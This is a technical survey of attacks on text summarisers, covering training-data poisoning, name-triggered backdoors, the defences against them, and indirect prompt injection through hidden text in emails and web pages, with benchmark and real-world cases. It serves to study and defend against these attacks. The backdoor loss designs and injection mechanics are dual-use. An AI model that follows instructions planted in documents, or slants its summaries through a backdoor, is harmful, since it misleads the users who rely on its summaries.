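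If the edit changes a fact, such as a date, the metric has to compare the summary with the edited article rather than the original. If the edit inserts text, scoring the summary against both versions is useful. For example, if a summary of a report on a minister's resignation includes an inserted sentence about baseball, the edited article supports that sentence but the original doesn't. A large gap between the two scores can therefore indicate that a summary contains inserted material.

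### False alarms and human checks

A study that reports the share of unfaithful summaries also has to allow for the checker's error rates. If a share $e$ of summaries really contain errors, and the checker catches a share $r$ of those but wrongly flags a share $f$ of the good ones, the share it flags is

$$er + (1-e)f$$

One of GauntletScore's decision models, on its own, catches about 67% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags about 11% of supported ones. If these rates held for summaries and an attack raised the true error rate from 10% to 30%, the flagged share would rise from 17% to 28%, only about half the true increase. If an attack instead caused no new errors but made the summariser paraphrase more, and this doubled the false alarm rate to 22%, the flagged share would rise from 17% to 26%, almost as much as when errors tripled.

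Telling these cases apart requires human labels. Godbole and Jia recommend choosing the summaries to label from different levels of word overlap, so the sample includes both copied text with small errors and heavy paraphrases. They also tested ways to correct a checker's estimate using labelled examples. The most dependable was to adjust the pass mark until the share of flagged claims matched the share that people had labelled unsupported. On one set of question answers, this cut the average misestimate from 14.4 percentage points to 3.4. Adjusting the pass mark for the highest balanced accuracy instead raised it to 20.2 points. In an attack study, the labels should cover summaries from before and after the attack, because a pass mark that works for one group may not work for the other.

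Reliable labels are hard to get. Kryściński and colleagues tried crowdsourcing and found the annotations too inconsistent to use, so they labelled their test sentences themselves. They cite an earlier study in which annotators reached good agreement only with twelve judgements per example. A test also needs enough summaries to distinguish a real rise in errors from chance. With 100 summaries from before an attack and 100 from after, a rise in errors from 10% to 30% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A sample of this size can therefore confirm a large effect, but a rise of five points could easily be chance.

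## Poisoned training data

An attacker who can alter a summariser's training examples can affect its summaries without changing the documents that users later submit. If the attacker leaves a training document unchanged but rewrites its summary, fine-tuning makes the rewritten summary more probable instead of the correct one. A single altered pair has little effect, but hundreds of pairs with the same kind of change cause the model to start making that change in its summaries of new documents.

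Thota and Nilizadeh print an altered summary of a report on American jobs. The alterations change "dropped to 8.2%" to "increased to 8.2%" in the statement about unemployment, and a blog's quoted reaction from "Bad number" to "Good number".

Poisoning of this kind affects summaries of any document, so a developer who reads a few of them may notice it. A backdoor, which also comes from tampering with training, is harder to notice because the model misbehaves only when a document contains a trigger, such as a particular name. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger.

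### Choosing which examples to corrupt

Thota and Nilizadeh chose the pairs to corrupt with influence functions, which estimate how much one training example affects a model's predictions. For a training example $z_i$ and a test example $z_t$, the influence is

$$I(z_i, z_t) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_t; \theta)^{\top} H_\theta^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z_i; \theta)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the negative log-probability of the correct summary. The training example's gradient shows which way that example pushes the parameters, and the test example's gradient shows how much that change would affect the test loss. $H_\theta$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves. Where it curves sharply, a single example can't move the parameters far because doing so would raise the loss on the other examples too much.

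Suppose a model has only one parameter, the two gradients are 2 and 3, and the Hessian is 4. The influence is $-3 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times 2 = -1.5$. The negative sign means giving the training example more weight would lower the test loss. Removing the example from a training set of 2,000 would raise the test loss by about 1.5/2,000, or 0.00075.

For a model with 400 million parameters, the Hessian has $1.6 \times 10^{17}$ entries, which makes it far too large to invert. Thota and Nilizadeh therefore used a method based on DataInf, which approximates the inverse.

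It is unclear how much this selection helped the attack. A pair's influence depends on its summary, so it changes once the attacker rewrites that summary. Thota and Nilizadeh also did not compare the selected pairs with randomly chosen ones. They calculated influence using their test collections, so if they later scored the attack on the same documents, the results would be better than a real attacker could expect.

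### More poison, more inverted summaries

Thota and Nilizadeh fine-tuned BART, T5 and PEGASUS on 2,000 pairs from Multi-News or Multi-XScience, after altering the summaries in 50 to 1,000 of them (2.5% to 50%). They used GPT-3.5 to invert the sentiment of the summaries in one version of the attack, and GPT-2, an older model without safeguards, to add toxic content in the other. To score the attack, they matched each sentence of a new summary to a sentence in the source and used a classifier to check whether the sentiment had flipped.

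Poisoning 5% of the training pairs with inverted summaries caused slight changes, and poisoning 30% strongly affected all three models. Toxic summaries caused fewer inversions, which became noticeable only after 15%, probably because GPT-2 added the toxic text at the end and left the rest unchanged. From 15% upwards, the new summaries had an average toxicity of 0.5 to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.68 for the poisoned training summaries. This average may cover only summaries with toxic content, because it would be surprising if all the new summaries were about as toxic as the poisoned ones when 85% of the training pairs were harmless.

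Thota and Nilizadeh also tested whether training pairs chosen for poisoning with one model work against another, as they would have to if a developer downloaded the poisoned dataset and trained a different model on it. The table shows the percentage of summaries that were inverted when they chose the pairs with BART and trained T5 on them.

| Poison and collection | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
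| Inverted, Multi-News | 23.48 | 80.42 | 88.53 | 90.61 | 93.52 |
| Inverted, Multi-XScience | 8.72 | 58.47 | 76.53 | 83.61 | 86.48 |
| Toxic, Multi-News | 4.82 | 7.63 | 38.47 | 68.52 | 78.49 |
| Toxic, Multi-XScience | 1.82 | 4.63 | 13.48 | 63.52 | 83.49 |

The choice of which training pairs to corrupt seems to matter most when the attacker can corrupt only a few. When 10% of Multi-News was inverted, PEGASUS inverted 19% of its summaries if the pairs had been chosen with BART and 55% if they had been chosen with T5. When 30% was inverted, both figures were around 84%.

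The exact percentages are doubtful. For each set of toxic pairs, the study trained two other models. At 30%, 40% and 50% poison, the two models' results differ by between 2.17 and 2.24 points in all 18 cases. Separate training runs would not normally produce such regular gaps. The general finding that more poison causes more inversions is still plausible, but it needs a replication with published outputs.

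The attack is also easy to notice. After training with 10% inverted summaries, a model wrote that "Thieves have not stolen more than 2 million worth of books" in its summary of a report on the theft of rare books. It added "not" to almost every sentence, and wrote that a dealer "does not tell Sky News" something he had said. The model had learned to negate sentences, which is cruder than presenting bad news as good.

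### A shift towards copying

Poisoning with inverted summaries also made the models copy more from their documents. Thota and Nilizadeh measured copying by finding the source sentence most similar to each summary sentence, using the cosine between sentence vectors, and averaging the similarities. BART began to copy more when 7.5% of the pairs were poisoned, and T5 and PEGASUS at 10%. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, a June 2026 preprint by Thota and Nilizadeh, reports the same shift in nine models. Before poisoning, encoder-decoder models scored 0.68 to 0.71, and language models without a separate encoder scored 0.59 to 0.63. After poisoning, scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.90.

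Neither study establishes why this happens. Part of the rise may come from the measure itself. Statements with opposite meanings can have similar vectors, so the claim that "Thieves have not stolen" the books could count as nearly copied.

Copying sentences from the source can even make a summary more faithful. In the 2024 study's example, the unpoisoned model summarised an article about stolen private photographs and wrongly claimed that the victims had posted the pictures themselves. After poisoning, the model copied its sentences almost word for word from the article, which avoided the error but made the summary wordier and less useful as an abstract.

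### Names that trigger slanted summaries

Earlier backdoors in text generators usually made the model produce a fixed phrase or mistranslate a particular word. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, built a backdoor that slants a summary while keeping it appropriate to the article. For example, a news summariser might work normally unless an article mentions a certain politician, in which case it writes a favourable summary. Because the trigger is a name that occurs in ordinary news, the attacker doesn't have to edit any articles. *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, calls this the first backdoor to exploit the fact that a text has several valid summaries.

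The attacker could write thousands of favourable summaries by hand, but this would take too long. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov instead assume that the attacker trains the model and can use a sentiment classifier to steer it. The difficulty is that the classifier reads words, whereas the summariser produces probabilities, and choosing words from those probabilities would stop gradients from passing back to the summariser. They therefore give the classifier blurred words, the probability-weighted averages that DASum uses in training. The full training loss is

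$$\ell = \alpha L_{\text{sum}}(x, y) + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{spin}}(x^*, z) + \frac{1}{c}\Big(\alpha L_{\text{sum}}(x^*, \tilde{y}) + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{spin}}(x, \bar{z})\Big)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are an ordinary article and its summary, and $x^*$ and $\tilde{y}$ are the same pair with the trigger in place of a name. The first term trains the model to summarise normally, and the second trains it to express the desired sentiment $z$ when the trigger is present. The third keeps triggered summaries close to the reference. The last trains the model to express the opposite sentiment $\bar{z}$ on articles without the trigger, so that the slant doesn't spread to them. The constants $\alpha$ and $c$ balance the terms.

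The next table shows the results for a small BART model with "Bolshevik" as the trigger and positive sentiment as the goal. The last three columns give the percentage of summaries that the classifier labelled positive.

| Collection | ROUGE-1, original model | ROUGE-1, backdoor with trigger | Positive, original model | Positive, backdoor without trigger | Positive, backdoor with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
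| XSum | 41.7 | 40.2 | 41.2 | 40.3 | 65.3 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 42.2 | 40.8 | 42.7 | 40.2 | 54.3 |
| SAMSum | 48.0 | 46.5 | 52.3 | 50.7 | 75.8 |
| BIGPATENT (patents) | 40.1 | 39.9 | 83.6 | 44.3 | 91.7 |
| Newsroom (news) | 38.6 | 35.0 | 48.9 | 48.4 | 51.3 |

The backdoor worked well on XSum and SAMSum but hardly at all on Newsroom. On patents, it also changed summaries without the trigger, cutting the positive share from 83.6% to 44.3%, probably because the last term of the loss pushed them too far towards negative sentiment. With 15 other triggers on XSum, the positive share ranged from 49.6% for "David Attenborough" to 70.7% for "Mozilla". Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that the slant depends on where the trigger appears, and that some news is too grim for a coherent positive summary.

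They conclude that the slanted summaries are still accurate by the standard measures, but they measured accuracy with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. One slanted summary, "A badass lion has escaped from the Karoo National Park in South Africa," has a ROUGE-1 score of 48.5, slightly higher than the unslanted summary's 47.6.

The backdoor can also spread through data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had the backdoored model summarise training articles containing the trigger, kept 79,960 summaries that were positive enough and similar enough to the references, and added them to XSum's 204,045 original pairs. A clean model trained on this mixture wrote positive summaries for 53.7% of articles with the trigger, compared with 41.2% for the original model. Passing on the backdoored model itself worked less well, with a figure of only 44.8% after a victim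 fine-tuned it on clean data.

A developer can look for such a backdoor by inserting possible trigger names into test documents and checking whether one name changes the summaries much more than the others. In a test with 40 company names, this correctly identified the trigger, "Twitter". "Facebook" also had an unusually large effect, probably because the model represents the two names similarly. The method works only if the developer's list includes the trigger name.

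*Trigger Where It Hurts* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2025) describes Sensitron, a program that writes natural-sounding trigger phrases and places them where the model is most sensitive. Most of the paper is about classifiers, but it also covers summarisers. On CNN/DailyMail, the backdoor makes GPT-2 add errors from a prepared list, such as swapped names, altered numbers or reversed causes. Adding Sensitron to three existing attacks raised their success rates from 89.5–95.8% to 95.3–98.1%. These rates are hard to interpret because Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they decided whether a summary contained a planted error. The reported 85.4% success rate with only 0.1% of the training data poisoned is for sentiment classification, so it isn't direct evidence about summarisation.

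An attacker using Sensitron has to get the trigger into the document, unlike Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attacker. The trigger phrases can also change the document's meaning. In one example, "published findings" becomes "published surprisingly definitive findings", so a summary that reported great certainty would be faithful to the edited text.

### Finding poisoned pairs by their influence

Thota and Nilizadeh's 2026 preprint is mainly about defence but also adds two attacks without triggers. In the first, GPT-5-mini changes one name, date or number in a training summary. In the second, it changes a few words about a demographic group, for example to put men in leadership roles more often. The experiments cover six collections and nine models of up to 13 billion parameters, including BART, Llama 3 and Vicuna.

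The results tables show how well the defences worked, but not how often the poisoned models got facts wrong or misrepresented a group. This gap matters particularly for the factual attack, because arbitrary changes to names and numbers don't teach a model any single false statement. They may teach it that a summary's details need not match the document, but the preprint doesn't report how strong this effect was.

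The defence for a developer who has the training data assumes that poisoned document-summary pairs have an unusually strong influence on the model. The developer fine-tunes the model on all the data, calculates each pair's average influence on 1,000 clean documents, and selects the 20% of pairs with the largest absolute influence. The developer then flags any selected pair whose summary reverses the document's sentiment, contains toxic text, has a low AlignScore, or describes one group much more negatively than another.

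Suppose 500 of 5,000 training pairs are poisoned, and the top 20% of the ranking contains 86% of them, the best result in the preprint's table. Then 430 of those top 1,000 pairs are poisoned, or 43%, compared with 10% of the full set, so the ranking makes poisoned pairs much easier to find.

The preprint gives inconsistent figures for this step. The top 20% held 87–89% of the poisoned pairs according to the text, but 71–86% according to the table, depending on the model and attack. The table also lists the complete method as finding 84–94% of the poisoned pairs. In every row, this is higher than the share in the top 20%, even though a filter can't find pairs that the ranking has already discarded. The 84–94% figures may therefore count only the poisoned pairs in the top 20%. If so, for BART and inverted sentiment, the method found 93% of 86%, or about 80% of all the poisoned pairs.

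The amount of poison the defence can find is also limited. If half of the training set is poisoned, the top 20% can contain at most 40% of the poisoned pairs, however good the influence estimates are. The preprint claims that its average recovery applies to poisoning rates up to 50%, but its detailed detection results are for a rate of 10%.

### Unlearning the detected pairs

The developer could remove the flagged pairs and train again from the original model. Thota and Nilizadeh instead try to reverse the pairs' effect on the existing model through gradient ascent:

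$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha \sum_{z_i \in B_t} \nabla_\theta L(z_i; \theta_t)$$

Unlearning adds this gradient, scaled by the step size $\alpha$, instead of subtracting it as ordinary training does. This makes the summaries in each batch $B_t$ of flagged pairs less probable. Unlearning doesn't teach the model what it should have written, and continuing for too long would damage the model's other abilities. The defence therefore takes at most 50 small steps and goes back to an earlier version of the model if ROUGE-1 on clean documents falls below 95% of its starting value.

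On average, unlearning removed the poisoned behaviour in 85.3% of cases and lowered ROUGE-1 by only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also reversed most of the shift towards copying. However, Thota and Nilizadeh judged recovery with some of the same tools they used to flag poisoned pairs, including the sentiment classifier and AlignScore, so an error these tools miss could go unflagged and then count as recovered. Human readers would be a more independent check.

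Retraining without the detected pairs recovered 100%. This is surprising, because any poisoned pairs the detector missed should still have been in the training set. Retraining took 18 minutes and unlearning took 14, but both first need a 14-minute influence calculation, so the totals are 32 and 28 minutes. For a small summariser, retraining seems the better choice. Unlearning saves more time on large language models, where it took about 8 minutes after a three-hour influence calculation, while retraining took several hours.

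The preprint also tests attackers who know about the defence. When they spread the poison over pairs with high, medium and low influence, the share of poisoned pairs detected fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. Recovery against such attackers is given as 78–82% in the introduction but as 89.2% and 90.8% in the results table, almost the same as the 90.5% for ordinary attacks. Thota and Nilizadeh designed these attacks as well as the defence, so an independent team might find weaknesses that they did not consider.

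### Auditing a model without its training data

A developer who downloads a finished summariser usually can't inspect the data behind it. For this case, the preprint proposes an audit that makes the eleven edits from the 2024 study to the opening sentences of test documents. It compares the exclusion rate after the edits, $E_{\text{edited}}$, with the rate on intact documents, $E_{\text{intact}}$:

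$$\text{SAP} = \frac{E_{\text{edited}} - E_{\text{intact}}}{E_{\text{intact}}}$$

SAP stands for Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations. The idea behind it is that poisoning makes a model depend more on the opening of a document, so small edits there have a larger effect. If a model omits the lead sentences from 10% of its summaries before such edits and 60% after them, its score is 5.

Clean models scored 3.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Models with 10% poisoned training data averaged 8.2 to 8.7, and those with 50% averaged 10.4 to 10.9. Thota and Nilizadeh report detecting every poisoned model with no false alarms.

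This result used a threshold of 7.5, but the preprint's stated rule, the clean models' average score plus two standard deviations, gives 6.0. That threshold would have wrongly flagged about 5% of clean models. Thota and Nilizadeh say only that 7.5 lies above the clean models' range. If they chose it after seeing the scores, the perfect result is less impressive.

The score also depends heavily on how often a model omits the lead sentences when the documents are intact. In the 2024 study, BART omitted them from 12.6% of its summaries of intact Multi-News documents and from an average of 80.9% across the eleven edits, which gives a score of 5.4. Even if the edits had removed the lead sentences from every summary, BART would have scored only 6.9 and passed the audit. A model can reach 8.2 only if it omits the lead sentences from fewer than about 11% of its summaries of intact documents.

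Poisoned models may therefore score highly partly because they copy more, which makes them include the opening sentences more often. A clean model that usually includes those sentences could fail the audit for the same reason. The 2024 results for Gemini 1.0 Pro, which omitted them only 5% of the time, give a score of 6.3, and there is no reason to think it was poisoned. Testing the audit on clean summarisers that copy heavily would show whether it detects poisoning or just a reliance on opening sentences.

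## Hidden instructions in documents given to deployed summarisers

Most summarisers in use today are language models that also answer questions and draft emails. An attacker can sometimes change such a model's summary by putting a plain English instruction in the document, without poisoning training data or carefully choosing synonyms. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the instruction comes from someone else's text rather than from the user.

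### The request and the document in one sequence

An application that summarises documents usually builds the model's input from a template. Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, write this as

$$P = \text{Combine}(T, C, f(I))$$

where $T$ is the template, $C$ is the document, $I$ is the user's request and $f(I)$ is the application's version of that request. The model receives only $P$, a single run of tokens. Its developers trained it to follow instructions, but the words themselves don't reveal who wrote them. If the report on the mayor's appeal includes a sentence telling AI assistants to say that the mayor won, the input contains two requests, and the model may follow both. Yi and colleagues suggest two causes: models can't reliably tell information from instructions, and they haven't learned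 to leave instructions in outside text alone.

A BART summariser would treat a hidden instruction as more text to summarise, like the irrelevant insertions in Fan and colleagues' experiment. An attacker would need something like Seq2Sick's gradient search to get chosen words into its summary, whereas prompt injection only requires an instruction asking for those words.

Injection can also be a fair edit when the added text is invisible on the page, because the document hasn't changed for a human reader and the original summary is still correct. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a detector for hidden instructions, compares such documents to adversarial examples for this reason. Visible instructions are harder to judge. A score for these attacks has to separate summaries that mention the page's request to AI assistants, which are faithful, from summaries that carry out the request, which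 are not what the user asked for.

### Summarisation in the BIPIA benchmark

Yi and colleagues built the BIPIA benchmark, in which summarisation is one of five tasks. For this task they inserted 75 test instructions into 100 XSum articles at the beginning, middle and end, which gives 22,500 inputs. Some instructions give the model an unrelated task, some change how it does the requested one, and others serve a specific malicious aim, such as promoting fake antivirus software. The researchers used fixed rules, a language-model judge and a language detector to determine whether an attack succeeded.

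The table shows the percentage of successful attacks for some of the 25 models. The last row averages all 25.

| Model | Summarisation | Email questions | Web questions | Table questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39.2 | 15.2 | 27.9 | 34.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 36.6 | 16.3 | 23.5 | 22.6 |
| Llama2-Chat-70B | 22.4 | 12.9 | 14.9 | 20.6 |
| Llama2-Chat-13B | 30.0 | 10.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |
| Vicuna-13B | 16.5 | 10.4 | 10.3 | 10.8 |
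| Mistral-7B | 16.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 6.0 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Average of 25 models | 21.0 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 8.8 |

(The paper's own averages are slightly lower, at 19.66% for summarisation, and don't match its individual results.)

All 25 models were easier to steer when summarising than when answering any of the three kinds of question. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the templates. In the question tasks, the user's question comes after the document, but in the summarisation task nothing follows the document, so an injected instruction can be the last one in the input. Injected instructions worked best at the end of a document and second best at the beginning. An attacker who exploits lead bias would edit the opening sentences instead.

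Yi and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. Across the text tasks, attack success rates correlated at 0.66 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers. For summarisation alone, their results give a correlation of about 0.5, which drops to about 0.25 without the two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo.

BIPIA's attack success rates may understate what a skilled attacker could do. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection methods, notes that the benchmark's instructions are plain commands, with no added technique to make the model follow them. An optimised string such as Liu and colleagues' might work more often.

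### What counts as a successful injection

Studies that use BIPIA don't all score it the same way, so the same set of summaries could get different success rates. In *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026), a language-model judge counts any influence of the injected instruction as a successful attack, even if the model also did the user's task, and leans towards that verdict when uncertain. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) uses GPT-3.5-turbo to decide whether the response deviates from the intended one.

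*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) avoids most of this uncertainty by testing 1,000 synthetic documents with variations on a simple keyword attack, whose success a program can easily check. However, this provides little evidence about attacks with subtler aims, such as a more favourable tone.

When an attacker's aim is subtler, researchers also need to know how often the model would produce the desired output without an attack. *LongPIBench* (2026) measures this in a task where a model reviews a scientific paper. Only 3% of the reviews met the attacker's goal without an injection, compared with 100% under every attack method tested. That baseline is too low to matter much, but many ordinary news summaries are already positive, so an attack that asks for positive summaries could look successful without having any effect.

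### Invisible text in web pages

Web pages contain text that browsers don't display, including comments in the code, descriptions for search engines and fully transparent passages. In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) made 141 pairs of pages, each with one clean version and one containing an invisible instruction. They gave two models each page's code and visible text, asked for a one-paragraph summary, and checked by hand whether the instruction had affected it.

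In one study, hidden instructions in pages changed 41 of 140 summaries by Llama 4 Scout (29.3%) and 22 of 140 by Gemma 9B (15.7%). In one case, an instruction in the page's metadata made the model summarise customer reviews in the style of a pirate. This counted as a successful attack, although the summary described the page accurately enough. The study doesn't separate changes of style from false statements, so its rates don't measure how often the summaries misled anyone.

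Verma and Yadav also measured how similar the summaries of the clean and injected pages were. The average ROUGE-L was 0.30 for Llama and 0.33 for Gemma, and the cosine similarity between sentence vectors was 0.70 for Llama and 0.69 for Gemma. The two models scored nearly the same, even though the attack succeeded almost twice as often against Llama. The scores are also low given that most injections failed, perhaps because the models worded their summaries differently each time, as Bhatnagar and colleagues' small models did.

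The text extraction method also affects which instructions reach the model. For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page with six instructions for AI assistants. His text extractor dropped one in a code comment and one in an image description, but passed on the other four as ordinary text, including three that a human visitor couldn't see. In Verma and Yadav's experiment, instructions in comments worked because the models received the page's code.

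### Figures for models released in 2026

Most of the newest results come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. The developers test agents, which can take actions such as sending emails or running code, and count harmful actions rather than bad summaries.

In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The benchmark consists of 1,130 attacks designed to make an agent leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or spend money. An attacker given 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the public versions of the other companies' models may have included some.

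OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for Sol. OpenAI used a larger set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, which probably explains why Sol did worse here than in Anthropic's test, so Astra's 8.5% is not comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%.

The number of attempts makes a large difference. If a single attempt works with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts works is

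$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

In Anthropic's test, a single attack on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time. The measured figure was 20.0%, which suggests that the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios where Sol was weak. For an attacker who sends the same email to a million people, the single-attempt rate is the relevant one. Opus 5's rate was 0.2%, which would still mean about 2,000 successes if it held for that email.

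These results indicate that leading models have become much harder to hijack, contrary to the pattern that Yi and colleagues found among older models. The results are weaker evidence about summaries, because adding a false sentence to a summary requires no suspicious action, and a model that refuses to forward private emails might still add one. Neither card's benchmark results measure how often a summary repeats or omits what an attacker wants it to. A new BIPIA-style test of summarisation on current frontier models would measure this.

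### Demonstrations in real products

A single reported case can show that an attack on a real product is possible, but not how often anyone tries it. It also can't show how often the attack works, because failed attempts usually go unreported.

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) describes an early example from March 2023, when the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information.

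The best-known case with email summaries involves Google's Gemini. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a demonstration that an unnamed researcher submitted to 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for reporting flaws in generative AI. An email contained an instruction in invisible text. When the recipient clicked the button for a summary, Gemini added a false warning that the recipient's password had been stolen, with a phone number to call. A journalist at Startup Daily also tested the flaw and found that the attack could be tailored further.

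The false warning is an extrinsic error because nothing in the visible email supports it. It would hardly change the ROUGE score if the rest of the summary stayed the same.

Google said it had no indication that anyone had manipulated Gemini in this way and that it was continuing to strengthen its defences, according to SC Media. Figueroa notes that Google had published countermeasures after similar reports in 2024, but that the technique still worked.

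Attackers can also mislead a summariser without hiding anything. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a case in which a fabricated email conversation misled one.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

In October 2026, the security company Barracuda described real phishing emails that contained hidden instructions for AI assistants. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, the recipient saw a password-protected attachment, while the hidden text could make an assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent. This is evidence of real abuse, but Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the article doesn't report that any assistant followed the instructions.

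People have also tried this in court. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) describes an instruction that lawyers in Brazil addressed to the court's AI system in a petition. The system flagged and blocked it. In Connecticut, a man representing himself used white text in his filings to hide an instruction for AI reviewers to agree with him. The court discovered it and withdrew his electronic filing privileges, although it said it did not use AI to review filings.

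The largest count of such instructions is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026), which analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. Most came from a few repeated templates, and about 70% were in parts of the code that browsers don't display. The count doesn't measure how often the instructions work. It also isn't a count of attacks on readers, because site owners as well as outside attackers can add them.

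### Links that ask for a summary and more

Microsoft (2026) found companies using a different method. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, the researchers found 50 such requests in links sent by email, from 31 companies in fields including health, finance and law. All were real businesses rather than criminals, and some could have used free tools made for the purpose.

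The instruction is in the link rather than the page, so the assistant receives it as part of the user's request, and telling the document and the request apart doesn't help. The summary may be entirely faithful. The damage comes later, if the assistant recommends the company because of what it stored in its memory, and none of the scores for summaries would detect this.

Microsoft says the effectiveness of the attempts it reports varied between assistants and over time. It doesn't report how many users clicked the links or how often an assistant stored the instruction. Microsoft says it protects its own assistant, Copilot, by filtering known injection patterns, separating user instructions from outside content, and giving users a page where they can delete stored memories. It says it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour in multiple cases, but gives no success rates from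 before and after the changes.

### Defences and their measured effect

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to follow instructions in the document, but this may do little on its own. In the spotlighting study, such a warning had almost no benefit for GPT-3.5-turbo.

Yi and colleagues combined a warning with three methods for marking where the document ends. The first shows the model worked examples in which the response ignores an injected instruction. The second puts the document in an earlier turn of the conversation and the user's request in the latest one. The third, which requires access to the model's parameters, adds special markers around the document and fine-tunes the model on attacked inputs paired with GPT-4's responses to the clean versions. The table gives the percentage of attacks on summarisation that succeeded.

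| Model | No defence | Worked examples | Request in a later turn | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39.2 | 30.8 | 18.1 | not possible |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 36.6 | 25.6 | 22.2 | not possible |
| Vicuna-7B | 21.2 | 21.5 | 8.2 | 0.4 |
| Vicuna-13B | 20.5 | 17.6 | 10.3 | 0.4 |

Putting the request in a later turn cut GPT-4's attack success rate by more than half without lowering its ROUGE-1 recall on clean inputs across the five tasks. This supports the idea that summarisation is vulnerable because the document normally comes last, although the warning may also have contributed to the drop.

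Fine-tuning almost eliminated the attacks, but it can damage a model's other abilities. Vicuna-13B's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 5.21 to 4.55. When Yi and colleagues trained it on the datasets' reference answers instead of GPT-4's responses, the score fell to 1.66. The training and test instructions differed in type but came from the same benchmark and appeared in the same three positions, so the 0.4% success rate may not hold against an attacker who studies the defence. Anthropic warns that a model can do well on a fixed set of known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

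Anthropic's own tests use attackers that adapt their methods. Its products include probes, which inspect incoming text for injected instructions before the model acts on it. In coding tasks, the probes reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 4.11% of attempts when the model answered without extended reasoning, and against Opus 5 from 0.41% to 0.18%. Most of the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 therefore came from the model rather than the probes. In an earlier test of its browser extension, Anthropic reduced the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4% with improved safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, but also cites OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved.

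A separate program can instead screen documents before the model receives them. The instruction-detection study scores its detector by the share of all documents that still lead to a successful attack. A detector that blocked every document would get a perfect score, so the share of harmless documents blocked needs to be reported too. False alarms are likely if the detector examines only the text. An article about prompt injection might openly quote an instruction, and *PhantomLint* points out that text alone can't show whether an instruction was visible to the reader.

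Figueroa and Barracuda both recommend removing invisible text before summarisation, which avoids that problem and should have stopped the Gemini demonstration. Neither gives a measured success rate. Removing invisible text would not affect a fabricated email thread in visible text, or an instruction in the user's own request.

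## Are summarisers harder to attack than classifiers?

Whether summarisers are harder to attack than classifiers seems to depend on what the attacker wants. A text classifier assigns a document one of a few labels, such as "sport" for a news story or "positive" for a film review. Forcing a summariser to write a particular sentence is harder than forcing a classifier to pick a particular label. Making a summariser write something wrong could well be easier than making a classifier choose the wrong label, but the published results are hard to compare.

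### The case that summarisers are harder

Cheng and colleagues argue that sequence-to-sequence models are more robust than image classifiers because edits are easier to notice in a text than in an image, and because the models have far more possible outputs. A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows about $6.6 \times 10^{35}$ eight-word summaries, while a classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs has 1,000 categories. Forcing the model to produce one exact summary is therefore hard, and it may be unable to produce some sentences at all.

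Their keyword attacks support this argument. On Gigaword, the success rate fell by more than half when the attack had to force three words into the output instead of one. On English-to-German translation, it fell from 100% to 69.6%, and the three-word attack changed an average of 5.3 words in sentences that averaged 11.5 words. Forcing a complete sentence should be much harder still.

A summariser also leaves out most of its source, so it might ignore edits to unimportant passages, as Chen and colleagues point out. Results from Cheng and colleagues seem to fit this. When their attacks changed one word and counted any change in the output as a success, they succeeded 76.24% of the time on summarisation and 98.8% on translation. Replacing almost any word should change a translation, whereas a summariser can leave that word out.

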